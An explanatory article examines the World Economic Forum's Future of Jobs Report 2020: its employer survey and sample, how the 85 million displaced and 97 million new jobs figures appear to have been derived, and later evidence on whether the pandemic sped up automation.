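# The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2020 and its "double disruption" forecast

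## What is the Future of Jobs Report 2020, and who was asked?

*The Future of Jobs Report 2020* is the World Economic Forum's forecast of how work would change between 2020 and 2025. It came out in October 2020, in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Forum is a Swiss foundation started in 1971 by Klaus Schwab, a business professor at the University of Geneva. It is best known for its annual meeting of executives and politicians in Davos, and it gets most of its money from about a thousand large member companies.

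The Forum estimated that by 2025 a shift of tasks from people to machines might displace 85 million jobs, and that 97 million new roles might emerge. A displaced job is one that disappears because machines have taken over its tasks; the person who held it may well have moved to other work. Executives expected machines to account for half the time spent on existing work tasks by 2025. Of the companies surveyed, 43% expected to cut staff because of new technology and 34% planned to add staff for the same reason. Employers thought 44% of their workforce could work remotely and half of all employees would need retraining. The Forum used the term "double disruption" because the recession and automation were hitting workers at the same time.

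The 2020 report was the third in a series. The first, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016), forecast that the coming changes would cause a net loss of 5.1 million jobs across 15 economies by 2020. *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* instead forecast a net gain, which the American newspaper The Columbian gave as 58 million. All three editions use the same basic method of asking large employers what they expect.

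### The survey and its sample

The 2020 questionnaire had 49 questions in four parts. Executives named the trends and technologies affecting their company, estimated how its jobs, skills and tasks would change, described its training programmes, and answered questions about the pandemic. The Forum took its lists of occupations, tasks and skills largely from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor system that describes 974 US occupations. In this scheme, a job role is a collection of tasks, and skills are the capabilities a person needs to do them well.

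The report is inconsistent about its time horizon. According to the methodology appendix, the survey covered plans up to 2024, and the charts of machine and human work in the industry profiles also use that year. The preface and summary use 2025, and the appendix doesn't explain the difference.

The Forum sent the questionnaire mainly to its own partners and constituents rather than to a random sample of companies. Local organisations, including Waseda University in Japan and the Confederation of British Industry, passed it on to companies in their countries. The Forum also distributed it through skills and innovation programmes that it supports in South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, India and Pakistan. Under the guidelines, these partners were to look for the largest companies by revenue or staff, and to match the mix of industries to each industry's share of GDP. The appendix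 gives no response rate, so readers cannot tell how many companies declined or whether they differed from those that answered.

Language may have narrowed the sample further. The questionnaire was available in English, Spanish, Japanese and Russian, so executives in China, Brazil or Germany had to answer in a foreign language. The survey for the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) was available in 12 languages, including Chinese and Portuguese.

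The Forum's final sample had 291 responses, from companies that together employed more than 7.7 million people. Multinationals made up 65% of the sample and large national companies the rest. Of the respondents, 52% worked in human resources departments. By rank, 12% of respondents were chief executives, 59% other top executives and 25% middle managers, with a few consultants and others.

The Forum left out companies with fewer than 100 employees because it considered questions about adopting technology most relevant to larger firms. It also left out the informal sector, meaning work outside formal contracts and registration. This excludes most workers in India, Pakistan and Indonesia, which are all in the sample. The 26 countries produce 80% of world GDP, but that is little evidence that the 291 companies represent them well. South Africa is the only African country on the list.

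The three editions compare as follows.

| Edition | Responses | Employees of responding companies | Industry groups | Economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 | more than 13 million | 9 | 15 |
| 2018 | 313 | more than 15 million | 12 | 20 |
| 2020 | 291 | more than 7.7 million | 15 | 26 |

Fewer companies answered the survey each time, and between 2018 and 2020 their total workforce fell by about half. Meanwhile, the Forum divided the answers among more industries and countries. With 291 responses and 15 industries, the average is about 19 companies per industry. The profile for transportation and storage seems to be based on even fewer. Its percentages for companies' workforce plans are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests 17 companies, and those for the pandemic questions fit 14. If one company had answered differently, a figure in that profile would have moved by six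 or seven percentage points.

The Forum reported that job creation was slowing and job destruction accelerating "in contrast to previous years". Different companies answered the survey in those years, so some of the change may come from who was in the sample.

### Answers from the first months of the pandemic

Companies responded between January and September 2020. In late February the Forum updated the questionnaire and added the section on COVID-19. Companies had completed 24% of the surveys by 23 March, when most economies were feeling the effects of the pandemic, and 36% by mid-April. If those shares refer to the final 291, roughly 70 companies answered before the lockdowns had fully set in, about 35 more answered by mid-April, and the remaining 186 or so answered after that.

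The Forum reasonably concludes that most answers captured some of the pandemic's impact, but the figures still pool executives who were forecasting from very different starting points. A company that replied in January was planning for a growing economy, while one that replied in May may have had its offices shut and part of its staff on government wage support. The appendix doesn't break down the answers by date, which would have been the obvious way to see how much the pandemic changed expectations.

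This could push the results either way. Early answers would pull the averages towards pre-pandemic plans and make the effect of the virus look too small. Later answers could overstate it if executives mistook an emergency for a lasting trend. Nobody in either group knew how long the restrictions would last or when vaccines would arrive. The Forum asked readers to interpret the results with caution because, in the early phases, companies "might not have been fully aware" of what the crisis meant for their workforce.

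### What executives can know about future headcount

A head of human resources knows how many people the company employs in each role, which vacancies stay open for months, and which software or machinery the company has already bought. For forecasting the next year or so, this is probably better information than an outside economist has. It is also decent evidence of whether demand for a role is rising or falling. If executives in many industries say they need fewer data-entry clerks, they are most likely describing a decline that has already begun.

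The number of jobs five years ahead is much harder to predict. How many people a company employs depends heavily on its sales, and an executive cannot foresee demand, competitors or interest rates over that span. Some companies will merge or close, and new companies, which the survey could not include, will hire people.

Adding up the companies' answers can also give a misleading total. Suppose a bank closes its payroll office and pays a small contractor to do the work. The bank reports a declining role, but the contractor, with 60 employees, is too small for the survey. The total then shows a loss, although the work has only moved. This could affect the results, because 41% of the companies surveyed in 2020 said they planned to use more contractors for specialised tasks.

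In the 2016 edition, only 53% of the heads of human resources surveyed were reasonably or highly confident that their workforce strategy was adequate for the coming changes. The most common barrier, named by 51% of respondents, was insufficient understanding of those changes. These answers come from an earlier sample, but the 2020 survey was similar and went to people in similar roles.

In the methodology appendix, the Forum wrote that the report aims to offer "guidance and stimulating discussion", and that readers should be careful about treating its findings as representative of all trends in an entire industry or country. That caution is hard to reconcile with the job totals in the tens of millions that the Forum derived from the same answers. The survey is more reliable as a record of what large employers intended in 2020.

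Another concern is the Forum's position in the debate about work. Critics have long accused it of helping companies capture public institutions, though it describes itself as impartial. The companies it thanked for guidance and support on this report included the staffing firms Adecco and ManpowerGroup and the online course providers Coursera and Udacity. Coursera also supplied data. One of the report's main recommendations is that governments do more to support retraining, and businesses like these could expect to gain from that. This does not mean that anyone distorted the figures, and the board that guided the work also included Sharan Burrow, head of the International Trade Union Confederation, and Guy Ryder, head of the International Labour Organization. But the survey went only to employers, so it did not record what workers expected.

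### The Jobs Reset Summit and the "Great Reset"

The Forum launched the report at the Jobs Reset Summit, an online event held from 20 to 23 October 2020. The launch release is dated 21 October, the second day. Each day had a theme, according to the invitation to journalists (World Economic Forum, 2020): economic growth, then work and wages, then education and skills, then equity and social justice. Alain Dehaze, the chief executive of Adecco, co-chaired the summit, according to a World Economic Forum page on his session. Anyone could watch the livestreams, but full participation required some form of Forum membership, according to *How to follow our Jobs Reset Summit 2020* (Di Caro, 2020).

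More than 1,000 leaders from government, business and civil society took part, according to the closing statement of the World Economic Forum (2020). The stated aim was "a new agenda for growth, jobs, skills and equity". Publications released alongside the jobs report included a dashboard of economic targets that go beyond GDP and a list of 20 "Markets of Tomorrow" that the Forum thought could create jobs. The Forum also produced a set of principles for the future of work with the consultancy Mercer and more than 60 heads of human resources.

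The commitments were mostly about training. Georgia, Greece and Turkey joined a network of national programmes to close skills gaps. Brazil's deputy economy minister announced that its programme would train more than 8 million people within two years, and Unilever said it would work with Walmart, Accenture and the software company SkyHive to move workers into new roles. These commitments contributed to the Reskilling Revolution, a Forum initiative from January 2020 that aimed to give one billion people better education, skills and jobs by 2030. Some speakers wanted to go further than training. Burrow called for a global fund for social protection, pointing out that about half of the world's people have none. The World Economic Forum's *Socially Responsible, Low-Carbon Capitalism Can Ensure 'Job-Full' Recovery From COVID-19* (2020) records that on the opening day the hedge-fund founder Ray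 Dalio argued that capitalism tends to widen wealth gaps and that "a coordinated effort" was needed to restructure it.

The word "reset" tied the summit to the Forum's larger "Great Reset" campaign to rebuild economies along fairer and greener lines after the pandemic. Deccan Herald's *WEF Davos summit to focus on The Great Reset in 2021* (2020) reported that this would be the theme of the next Davos meeting. In the jobs report's preface, Schwab and Saadia Zahidi, the Forum director in charge of the project, call for a "Global Reset" towards a fairer and more sustainable system, and the introduction to the first chapter ends with the need for a "Great Reset". The report therefore argues for a programme as well as presenting survey results.

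The Forum held a second, smaller Jobs Reset Summit on 1 and 2 June 2021. It had the same four themes as the first, according to Salyer's preview, *Everything you need to know about the Jobs Reset Summit* (2021). The World Economic Forum (2021) counted just over 500 leaders and announced an alliance of 18 companies and course providers on a common language for skills, and a partnership of 14 companies on standards for good work. By then the slogan had become "building back broader". The next edition of the jobs report came out in 2023, just before the Forum's Growth Summit, which is described in *Growth Summit 2023* (World Economic Forum, 2023).

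### Press coverage

The World Economic Forum's *Outcomes from the Jobs Reset Summit 2020* (2020) claims more than 2,900 media mentions for the event. Some outlets reprinted the launch release, which was bolder than the report. The report says new roles "may emerge", but the release as reprinted in Scoop's *Recession and Automation Changes Our Future of Work* (2020) says a robot revolution "will create 97 million new jobs". The version in Eurasia Review's *Recession And Automation Changes Future Of Work, But There Are Jobs Coming* (2020) also uses "will", although it limits the 85 million to medium and large businesses in 15 industries and 26 economies. Similarly, the Forum's 2016 summary said trends "could lead to" a net loss of jobs, but its release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), presented the loss as something that would happen.

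Journalists who wrote their own stories were sometimes more careful. Tech Brew's *Automation's Still the Future of Work, but Covid-19 may Mean Short-Term Shifts* (2020) kept the forecast's "could" and also cited data suggesting that demand for some automation-related jobs had recently fallen. The headline figure in *'345 million jobs gone'* (2020), from the German broadcaster DW, is separate from the forecast. It comes from a remark by Zahidi, who converted the working hours lost to workplace closures into an equivalent number of jobs. Many of those hours were lost by people who were still employed. Salyer later put the loss for 2020 as a whole at the equivalent of 255 million full-time jobs.

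## How were the 85 million and 97 million calculated, and did they come true?

Employers in the survey expected declining roles to shrink from 15.4% of their workforce to 9% by 2025, a fall of 6.4 percentage points. They expected emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%, a rise of 5.7 points. The World Economic Forum used these figures to estimate that 85 million jobs might disappear and 97 million might emerge across the 15 industries and 26 economies in the report, which would be a net gain of 12 million jobs.

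The percentages imply a net loss of jobs, because the expected fall is larger than the expected rise. The surveyed companies employed about 7.7 million people, so a 6.4% fall is about 493,000 jobs lost and a 5.7% rise is about 439,000 gained, for a net loss of roughly 54,000. The headline figures instead give a net gain of 12 million.

### Working backwards from the totals

To convert the survey's percentages into millions of jobs, the Forum had to apply them to a base number of jobs. It didn't publish that base, but division gives a rough estimate. If 85 million jobs are 6.4% of the base, the base is about 1.33 billion jobs. If 97 million are 5.7% of it, the base is about 1.70 billion. The two results should match, but they differ by more than 370 million jobs, which is too much for rounding to explain.

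The methodology appendix contains no formula for the job totals, so any explanation of the gap is a reconstruction.

The Forum may have assumed that total employment would grow. For example, a company has 1,000 employees, with 154 in declining roles and 78 in emerging ones, and grows to 1,067 employees over five years. Declining roles now make up 9% of the workforce, or 96 people, so the company has lost 58 of these jobs, compared with 64 if it had not grown. Emerging roles make up 13.5%, or 144 people, a gain of 66, compared with 57 without growth. Growth turns a net loss of 7 jobs into a net gain of 8, and the ratio of 58 lost to 66 gained is almost the same as 85 to 97. A starting base of about 1.47 billion jobs and growth of about 6.7% over the period reproduce both published totals.

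With two unknowns and two totals, some solution was almost bound to exist, so the fact that the numbers fit proves little. An endnote in the World Economic Forum's 2018 edition provides better support. In it, the Forum explained that it had applied employers' percentages to employment figures for both the first and last years of the forecast. The figures came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The 2020 survey built on the 2018 method, and growth of 6.7% over five years is only about 1.3% a year.

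If the Forum calculated the figures this way, the 12 million is the forecast net change in jobs only in roles that employers considered emerging or declining, not in total employment. In the reconstruction, total employment rises by about 99 million, and about 87 million of those extra jobs are in roles that employers put in neither group.

Weighting could also produce the gap. Suppose the survey covered two industries equally. In one, declining roles lose 8 points and emerging roles gain 4. In the other, declining roles lose 4.8 points and emerging roles gain 7.4. The plain averages are the published 6.4 and 5.7. But if the second industry actually employs 73% of workers, the weighted figures are about 5.7% lost and 6.5% gained. Applied to a single base of 1.5 billion jobs, these give 85 million and 97 million. Weighting by country could have the same effect.

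It is also unclear how the percentages were calculated. In one place the Forum describes them as shares of the respondents' total employee base, but in the introduction it writes that "on average" 6% of a company's workers would be fully displaced, which suggests an average across companies. If so, a firm with 200 employees would count as much as one with 200,000, and the 493,000 and 439,000 above would not be the companies' true totals either. The published figures don't show which of these explanations is right, and the Forum may have combined several of them.

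### Whose jobs are in the base?

The implied base for 2020, 1.33 to 1.70 billion, is between 76% and 98% of all the employees in the world, based on the ILO estimate of 1.739 billion cited in the World Economic Forum's 2023 edition. The same edition also cites an ILO estimate of 3.283 billion workers of all kinds, including informal ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the launch release's limit to medium and large businesses. The 26 economies include China, India, the United States and Indonesia, so they certainly have 1.5 billion workers between them, but many work in small firms or for themselves. The Forum would probably have had to include most of these workers to reach that total, although its survey left out small firms.

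### How the other editions did it

The Forum explained its calculation in more detail in 2018. Employers expected declining roles to fall from 31% to 21% of their workforce by 2022 and emerging roles to rise from 16% to 27%. For the surveyed companies, which had just over 15 million employees, the Forum estimated a loss of 0.98 million jobs and a gain of 1.74 million. It then multiplied both numbers by about 76 to get 75 million and 133 million. Because the multiplier was the same, the headline figures had the same ratio of losses to gains as the sample.

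The 2018 figures are also hard to reproduce, because ten percent of 15.1 million is 1.5 million jobs, not 0.98 million. Workforce growth could explain the lower losses, but enough growth to do so would also push the gains well above 1.74 million. The calculation must have included something else, possibly company size. The Forum also described the base in two ways, as large firms' share of the global non-agricultural workforce in the report and as large firms in 20 economies in the press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018).

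In the 2018 edition, the World Economic Forum called its totals "one set of estimates" from a range and advised readers to treat them with caution, but in 2020 it gave a single pair of numbers.

By 2023 the Forum had changed its method. It estimated growth or decline for each occupation separately and multiplied it by ILO counts of employees in that occupation, leaving out occupations with too few survey answers. This produced a stated base of 673 million jobs, with 69 million forecast to be created and 83 million lost by 2027. The 2020 totals had implied a base at least twice as large. The 2023 base excludes China, India and Indonesia because the detailed occupational data did not cover them. The Forum wrote that going beyond the 673 million "would require unfounded assumptions" about the structure of labour markets.

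The headline totals depend heavily on the number of jobs used as the base. The 2020 percentages would have meant 43 million jobs lost and 38 million gained if applied to 673 million jobs. The 2023 results would have meant about 214 million lost and 178 million created if applied to all 1.739 billion employees.

The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2016) forecast a loss of 7.1 million jobs, or 5.1 million net, between 2015 and 2020. The Forum's *Jobs outlook* (2025), a chapter of the latest *Future of Jobs Report*, forecasts 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030.

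| Edition | Period | Jobs lost (millions) | Jobs created (millions) | Net (millions) | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 7.1 | 2.0 | −5.1 | about 1.9 billion workers in the economies covered |
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 75 | 133 | +58 | about 1.15 billion, implied |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 85 | 97 | +12 | 1.33 to 1.70 billion, implied |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 83 | 69 | −14 | 673 million, stated |
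| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 92 | 170 | +78 | about 1.2 billion, implied |

The 2016 base comes from Bloomberg (2016), which put the 15 economies at about 65% of the world's workforce. A loss of 7.1 million jobs is 0.4% of that base, compared with 6.4% in the 2020 forecast. Employers' expectations are unlikely to have changed that much in four years, so most of the increase probably comes from a difference in method.

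Because of these differences, the editions do not form a series, although the Forum has sometimes treated them as one. When the 2020 report came out, the Forum's Saadia Zahidi told reporters that "the rate of job destruction has gone up", according to the NZ Herald, which compared the new totals with those of 2018. But 75 million jobs over four years is more per year than 85 million over five. Measured as a share of the workforce, the expected decline also got smaller: employers expected declining roles to shrink by 10 percentage points in the 2018 report and 6.4 in the 2020 report. Expected job creation did slow, from 11 points to 5.7.

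### Which occupations were supposed to grow and shrink?

The Forum ranked 20 growing and 20 declining occupations. The top ten of each were as follows.

| Rank | Increasing demand | Decreasing demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data analysts and scientists | Data entry clerks |
| 2 | AI and machine learning specialists | Administrative and executive secretaries |
| 3 | Big data specialists | Accounting, bookkeeping and payroll clerks |
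| 4 | Digital marketing and strategy specialists | Accountants and auditors |
| 5 | Process automation specialists | Assembly and factory workers |
| 6 | Business development professionals | Business services and administration managers |
| 7 | Digital transformation specialists | Client information and customer service workers |
| 8 | Information security analysts | General and operations managers |
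| 9 | Software and applications developers | Mechanics and machinery repairers |
| 10 | Internet of things specialists | Material-recording and stock-keeping clerks |

Two occupations appear on both full lists. Business services and administration managers rank 12th among the growing roles and sixth among the declining ones, and mechanics and machinery repairers rank 18th and ninth. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the Forum explained similar overlaps in 2018 by noting that one industry may need more of a role while another needs less. But the lists are a poor guide for someone choosing a career, because whether a role is growing depends on the industry.

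The lists rank roles without giving job numbers, and it is hard to see how the growing roles could add up to 97 million. Most are specialist jobs that employ few people compared with factory work or retail. The 2023 edition did estimate numbers by occupation, and it forecast that digital roles such as e-commerce and digital marketing specialists would grow by only about 4 million jobs. The 2020 report also mentions care work and green jobs, which could employ many more people, but the Forum lacked the data to include them in its analysis of emerging job groups.

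### Did it happen?

No official statistic counts jobs displaced by technology. Statistical offices count the people working in each occupation, and some track hiring and layoffs, but they don't record whether a machine took over the work. Suppose an insurer with 40 data entry clerks installs software that reads forms. Ten clerks retire and aren't replaced, and five move to customer service. By the Forum's definition, the software has displaced 15 jobs, though nobody has become unemployed. The official figures show 15 fewer clerks, as they would if the insurer had cut those jobs because it lost customers.

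New roles are hard to count because standard labour data can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*. This is partly because occupational categories change slowly, so a new kind of specialist may be counted under an older category for years.

Total employment can't be used to test the forecast either. The pandemic destroyed more jobs in two months than the Great Recession did in the United States in two years, according to the World Economic Forum (2020). Worldwide employment then recovered and by 2025 was well above its 2020 level. The increase was far larger than the forecast's net gain of 12 million, but much of it came from businesses reopening and from population growth. The same increase could have occurred whether 85 million jobs were displaced or 10 million.

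There are still reasons to think 85 million was too high. The 2020 report cites US data showing that nearly 2.6 million jobs disappeared between 2007 and 2018 in shrinking occupations such as filing clerks, data entry keyers and payroll clerks. The United States had roughly 150 million jobs before the pandemic, so the forecast's 6.4% would mean losing more than 9 million. Jobs would have had to disappear several times faster than in the previous decade. Yet employers surveyed for the 2023 edition reported almost no increase in automation since 2020.

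The Forum does not appear to have published a full check of the two totals. *The AI Displacement Report Card* (DoDataThings, 2026), an online newsletter, judged the 85 million too high by at least a factor of ten and estimated that AI had displaced 200,000 to 300,000 jobs in the United States. This is weak evidence, because the forecast covered machines and software of every kind, not only AI, and a US figure is a poor guide to the other 25 economies. The newsletter is probably right that the forecast was too high, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

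The occupation lists are easier to check, at least for whether each occupation grew or shrank. In official US figures, the number of data entry keyers fell between 2020 and 2024, as employers had expected, and the number of software developers rose. But the number of accountants and auditors, fourth on the declining list, also rose. Employers may have correctly expected software to take over much of the routine work in accounting but wrongly concluded that they would need fewer accountants.

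More recent evidence suggests that office employment in the United States has weakened. A November 2026 study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would have predicted (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause.

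A job that a company never fills because software does the work would count as displaced in the Forum's sense, so the finding is relevant. But the shortfall can't be read as a count of displaced jobs, because its size depends on how long the old trend would have continued, and higher interest rates or a correction after the 2021–2022 hiring boom could explain part of it. White-collar work also includes occupations from both of the Forum's lists. If AI is the cause, much of the effect probably comes from generative AI, which spread through offices only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, two years after employers answered the survey.

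## Did the pandemic speed up automation, as "double disruption" implied?

The Forum claimed that the pandemic was making companies automate faster, not just that the pandemic and automation were disrupting work at the same time. Saadia Zahidi said that COVID-19 had "accelerated the arrival of the future of work", according to Procurement and Supply's *Five Ways Businesses Around The World Are Adapting In Response To COVID-19* (2020). The Forum also raised the possibility of a "jobless recovery", in which the economy grows again but employment does not.

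The recession was severe, though shorter than many forecasters feared. There is much less evidence that it made companies automate faster.

### The recession and who lost work

In the United States, unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.7% in April. During the financial crisis, the rise from 4.7% to nearly 10% had taken a year and a half. The World Economic Forum reported that between the second quarters of 2019 and 2020, unemployment rose by 8.5 percentage points in the United States, 6 in Canada and 9 in Colombia, but by only 1.5 in Australia. Germany, France, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom also fared better. One reason was furlough schemes, in which governments paid part of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. These schemes supported nearly 60 million workers, and official statistics generally count people on furlough as employed.

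The most detailed evidence on who lost work came from the research institute of ADP, an American payroll company, which followed US workers from February to May 2020. In that time, a quarter of them left or lost their jobs. Of that quarter, 82% were still out of work in May (about one in five of all the workers followed), 14% had returned to the same company and 5% had found work elsewhere.

These workers were younger and worse paid than those who kept their jobs. Women who dropped out of employment had earned $18 an hour on average, compared with $26 for women who stayed in work. For men, the averages were $22 and $32. Companies tended to call back their better-paid staff. In retail, recalled workers earned $27 an hour, while those still out of work had earned $17.80. The worst losses were in arts and entertainment and in hotels and restaurants.

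ADP's figures show the effect of lockdowns. Theatres and hotels let people go because they had no customers, and few could have installed new machines by May. But the Forum used "displaced" both for these workers and for jobs lost to machines, so a reader could easily take lockdown losses as evidence of automation.

The Forum also cited an OECD scenario for a second wave of infections, in which average unemployment in member countries would reach 12.6% by the end of 2020 and still be 8.9% a year later. The second wave came, but unemployment was about 7% at the end of 2020 and under 6% a year later. By July 2022 US unemployment was back at 3.5%, so the feared jobless recovery did not happen, at least in the United States. Automation may still have sped up, since people who lose a job to a machine can find another one.

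### What employers planned

The World Economic Forum asked companies how they were responding to COVID-19, but the report's text and chart show different results. The chart is in the PDF edition, *Future of Jobs 2020* (2020).

| Planned response | In the text | In the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up digitalisation of work processes | "just over 80%", but described as automation | 84% |
| Speed up automation | 50%, described as automation of jobs | 50%, described as automation of tasks |
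| Cut staff temporarily | more than one-quarter | 28% |
| Cut staff permanently | one in five | 13% |

A company that moves its meetings to video calls has digitalised without automating, because no machine has taken over anyone's task. The chart gives digital tools and video conferencing as examples, and the executive summary also uses "digitalize" for the 84%, so the text is probably wrong. Its "one in five" may come from an earlier count, since the Forum introduced these results as "early evidence".

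The confusion also appeared in the press. Vice's *A Data-Driven Guide to Whether a Machine Will Be Doing Your Job* repeated the claim that just over 80% of business leaders were accelerating automation. It also reported that 83% planned to accelerate the automation of tasks, but in the Forum's chart 83% is the share planning more remote work.

The report's conclusion has a similar problem. The World Economic Forum wrote there that job creation "is starting to lag behind job destruction", which fits the survey's percentages but not the headline forecast of more new roles than displaced jobs.

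Half of companies planning to speed up automation is still a lot, but the question did not measure how much they would automate. A bank that bought one piece of software six months early would count the same as a carmaker that rebuilt a factory. Many such plans also depend on money a company may not have a year later.

In response to a separate question about changes up to 2025, 43% of companies expected to cut staff because of technology and 34% expected to add staff because of it. Some companies may have chosen both answers, for example because they planned to employ fewer payroll clerks and more programmers. In the same chart, 32% of companies expected to expand their workforce and 15% to reduce it, apparently for reasons other than technology. So most employers do not seem to have expected the recession itself to shrink their workforce for long, and more of them expected cuts because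 of technology.

### Why a recession might speed up automation

A recession can determine when a company automates jobs, even if the technology has existed for years. Suppose a company employs 50 people to process invoices, and software could do most of their work. In a good year, the managers may leave things as they are, because dismissing people is expensive and unpopular and the change would interrupt a profitable business. Then sales collapse and the company lays off 20 of the 50. When customers return, it can hire 20 people or buy the software, which it can now do without dismissing anyone.

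There is good evidence that earlier recessions sped up automation. Economists call work routine if it follows a well-defined set of procedures, as bookkeeping and much assembly work do. Since the 1980s, almost all the job losses in US routine occupations have come during recessions, according to research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, among others. Many of those jobs never returned. Gaggl and Kaufmann (2012) found that the behaviour of routine employment changed around 1990, and that without this change employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after the next three recessions.

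The risk of infection in a pandemic gives companies another reason to automate. A slaughterhouse that relies on machines is less likely to have to close because of an outbreak. Lockdowns and fear of illness can also leave companies short of staff even when demand is high. Autor and Reynolds, in *The nature of work after the COVID crisis*, predicted this kind of "forced automation", along with more telework and a larger share of business for big companies. The Pennsylvania Turnpike, a toll road, for example, switched to cashless payment because of the virus and decided in June 2020 to lay off 500 toll collectors permanently.

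Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued that companies unsure about the supply of labour might also automate more, even though demand was weak. In their model, described in Bloomberg's *Fed Paper Says Companies May Automate More Jobs During Pandemic*, automation softens the recession by raising productivity.

### Why it might slow automation down

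Companies usually invest less in a recession, including in machines. A restaurant chain with half its tables empty has little reason to buy ordering kiosks, and may not have the cash. High unemployment also makes it easier to hire people at low wages, which weakens the case for replacing them. The Philadelphia Fed's *Does COVID-19 Accelerate Automation?* (2020), a set of slides from an event with the economist David Autor, mentions this lower wage pressure in low-paid services and adds that labour-saving inventions "will be waiting when labor markets eventually tighten again".

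Furlough schemes discourage automation too. If the 20 invoice clerks are at home on government support, they still have their jobs and know how to do them. Their employer can bring them back with a phone call instead of installing new software, which may take a year. Many American companies also expected to recall the people they had laid off.

The theory does not settle whether the pandemic sped up automation, because the effect depends on how long the recession lasts and which jobs it destroys. The pandemic differed from earlier recessions in both respects. The recovery was fast, and many of the lost jobs, such as waiting tables, involved serving people in person and were not lost to automation.

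### The early evidence from the United States

At the time, several economists thought automation was already speeding up. Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, said in a speech in early October that the transition was happening at "lightning speed" (Philadelphia Fed, 2020). The bank had just released a study of the question, which the Forum cited in its report.

Ding and Saenz Molina (2020), in *"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?*, compared US jobs in automatable occupations with other US jobs. They counted an occupation as automatable if Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated at least a 70% chance that existing technology could take it over. In January 2020, about 61 million jobs were in automatable occupations and 91 million were not.

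By April, the automatable group had lost 21.9% of its jobs and the other group 10.6%, a gap of 11.3 percentage points. By August the gap had shrunk to 4.2 points, or about 2.6 million jobs.

Automatable jobs may have had larger losses because of lockdowns rather than automation, since cashiers and waiters count as automatable and were also the people most affected by lockdowns. Ding and Saenz Molina tried to account for this by comparing jobs that were similarly exposed to the pandemic. In August, automatable jobs still had losses 5.7 points larger among jobs that people could not do from home, but the gap had disappeared among those they could. Lockdowns mattered less outside the service industries, and the gap there was 5.8 points.

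This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but the groups are broad. A hotel receptionist and a nurse both have to be at work in person, yet governments closed hotels and kept hospitals open. The gap was also much smaller when the economists sorted jobs by how routine they were instead of by Frey and Osborne's estimates. That matters because the evidence from earlier recessions is mostly about routine jobs.

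The researchers gave "a tentative yes" when asking whether COVID-19 had led to forced automation. They acknowledged that they could not observe whether a machine had replaced anyone. But they found that people in automatable occupations had lost more jobs, which would give employers an opportunity to automate.

The best reason to take that opportunity seriously was the aftermath of the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2010, automatable occupations lost 9.7% of their jobs and the others only 0.4%. Eight years later, employment in the automatable group was barely above its 2007 level, while in the others it was 11% above. Automation probably explains part of this, although the collapse in house building and competition from imports also hurt many of the same occupations. But employment recovered much faster from the pandemic, so companies had less time to get used to working without the people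 they had laid off. Almost 60% of the jobs lost by April 2020 had returned by August, and total US employment passed its earlier peak in 2022.

### The machine share of tasks

The Forum's surveys allow a more direct test. In three editions, it asked executives how much of their companies' work was done by machines and algorithms, and how much would be in a few years.

| Edition | Machine share at the time | Expected machine share |
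|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 52% by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |

The forecast for machines' share of work in 2025 fell from 52% in the 2018 report to 47% in the 2020 report. The World Economic Forum rounded 47% up to parity between people and machines, and wrote that this finding from 2018 "continues to hold". If the pandemic was speeding up automation, executives would probably have raised their forecasts. The two surveys covered different companies, which could explain some of the drop, but the drop isn't evidence that automation sped up.

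To rise from 33% to 47% in five years, the machine share would have had to grow by nearly three percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 40% by early 2023, but executives put it at 34%.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* accepted that the forecast had been wrong, calling the change in automation since 2020 a "negligible 1% increase" that contradicted what employers had expected. It suggested that technology had augmented work instead of automating it, helping people with their tasks without taking them over. The survey cannot really show this, because it only divided work between people and machines. Little change in the machine share could also mean that companies had not changed much.

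Employers' old forecast was 47% by 2025, and their new one was 42% by 2027. The Forum described this as a drop of five points, but the forecasts were for different years. If the share rose steadily from 34% in 2023 to 42% in 2027, it would be 38% in 2025, about nine points below the old forecast for that year.

These numbers are executives' rough guesses at the share of their company's work done by machines. A one-point change between different groups of companies could easily be noise. Still, if automation had sped up as much as employers expected in 2020, it would be surprising if the 2023 survey showed almost none of it.

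The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) does not show whether machines reached 47%, because the Forum changed the question. It divided tasks into those done mainly by people, mainly by technology, or by a combination of both. According to *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, an online summary, employers put the shares at 47%, 22% and 30% respectively, and expected each to be about a third by 2030.

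The 22% can't be compared directly with the earlier 34%, because the 2025 survey added a category, "both", for work shared by people and machines. Earlier surveys made executives divide such work between the two, for example when an accountant uses software to match payments to invoices and then checks the doubtful cases. The machine share in 2025 is 22% if none of the combined tasks count as machine work, 37% if half of them do and 52% if all of them do. The old forecast of 47% is within this range. It would be too high if half were the right proportion, but there is no particular reason why it should be.

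### Did companies buy more robots?

Robot sales are a useful check because they don't depend on executives' guesses. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. About 5 million are now in use.

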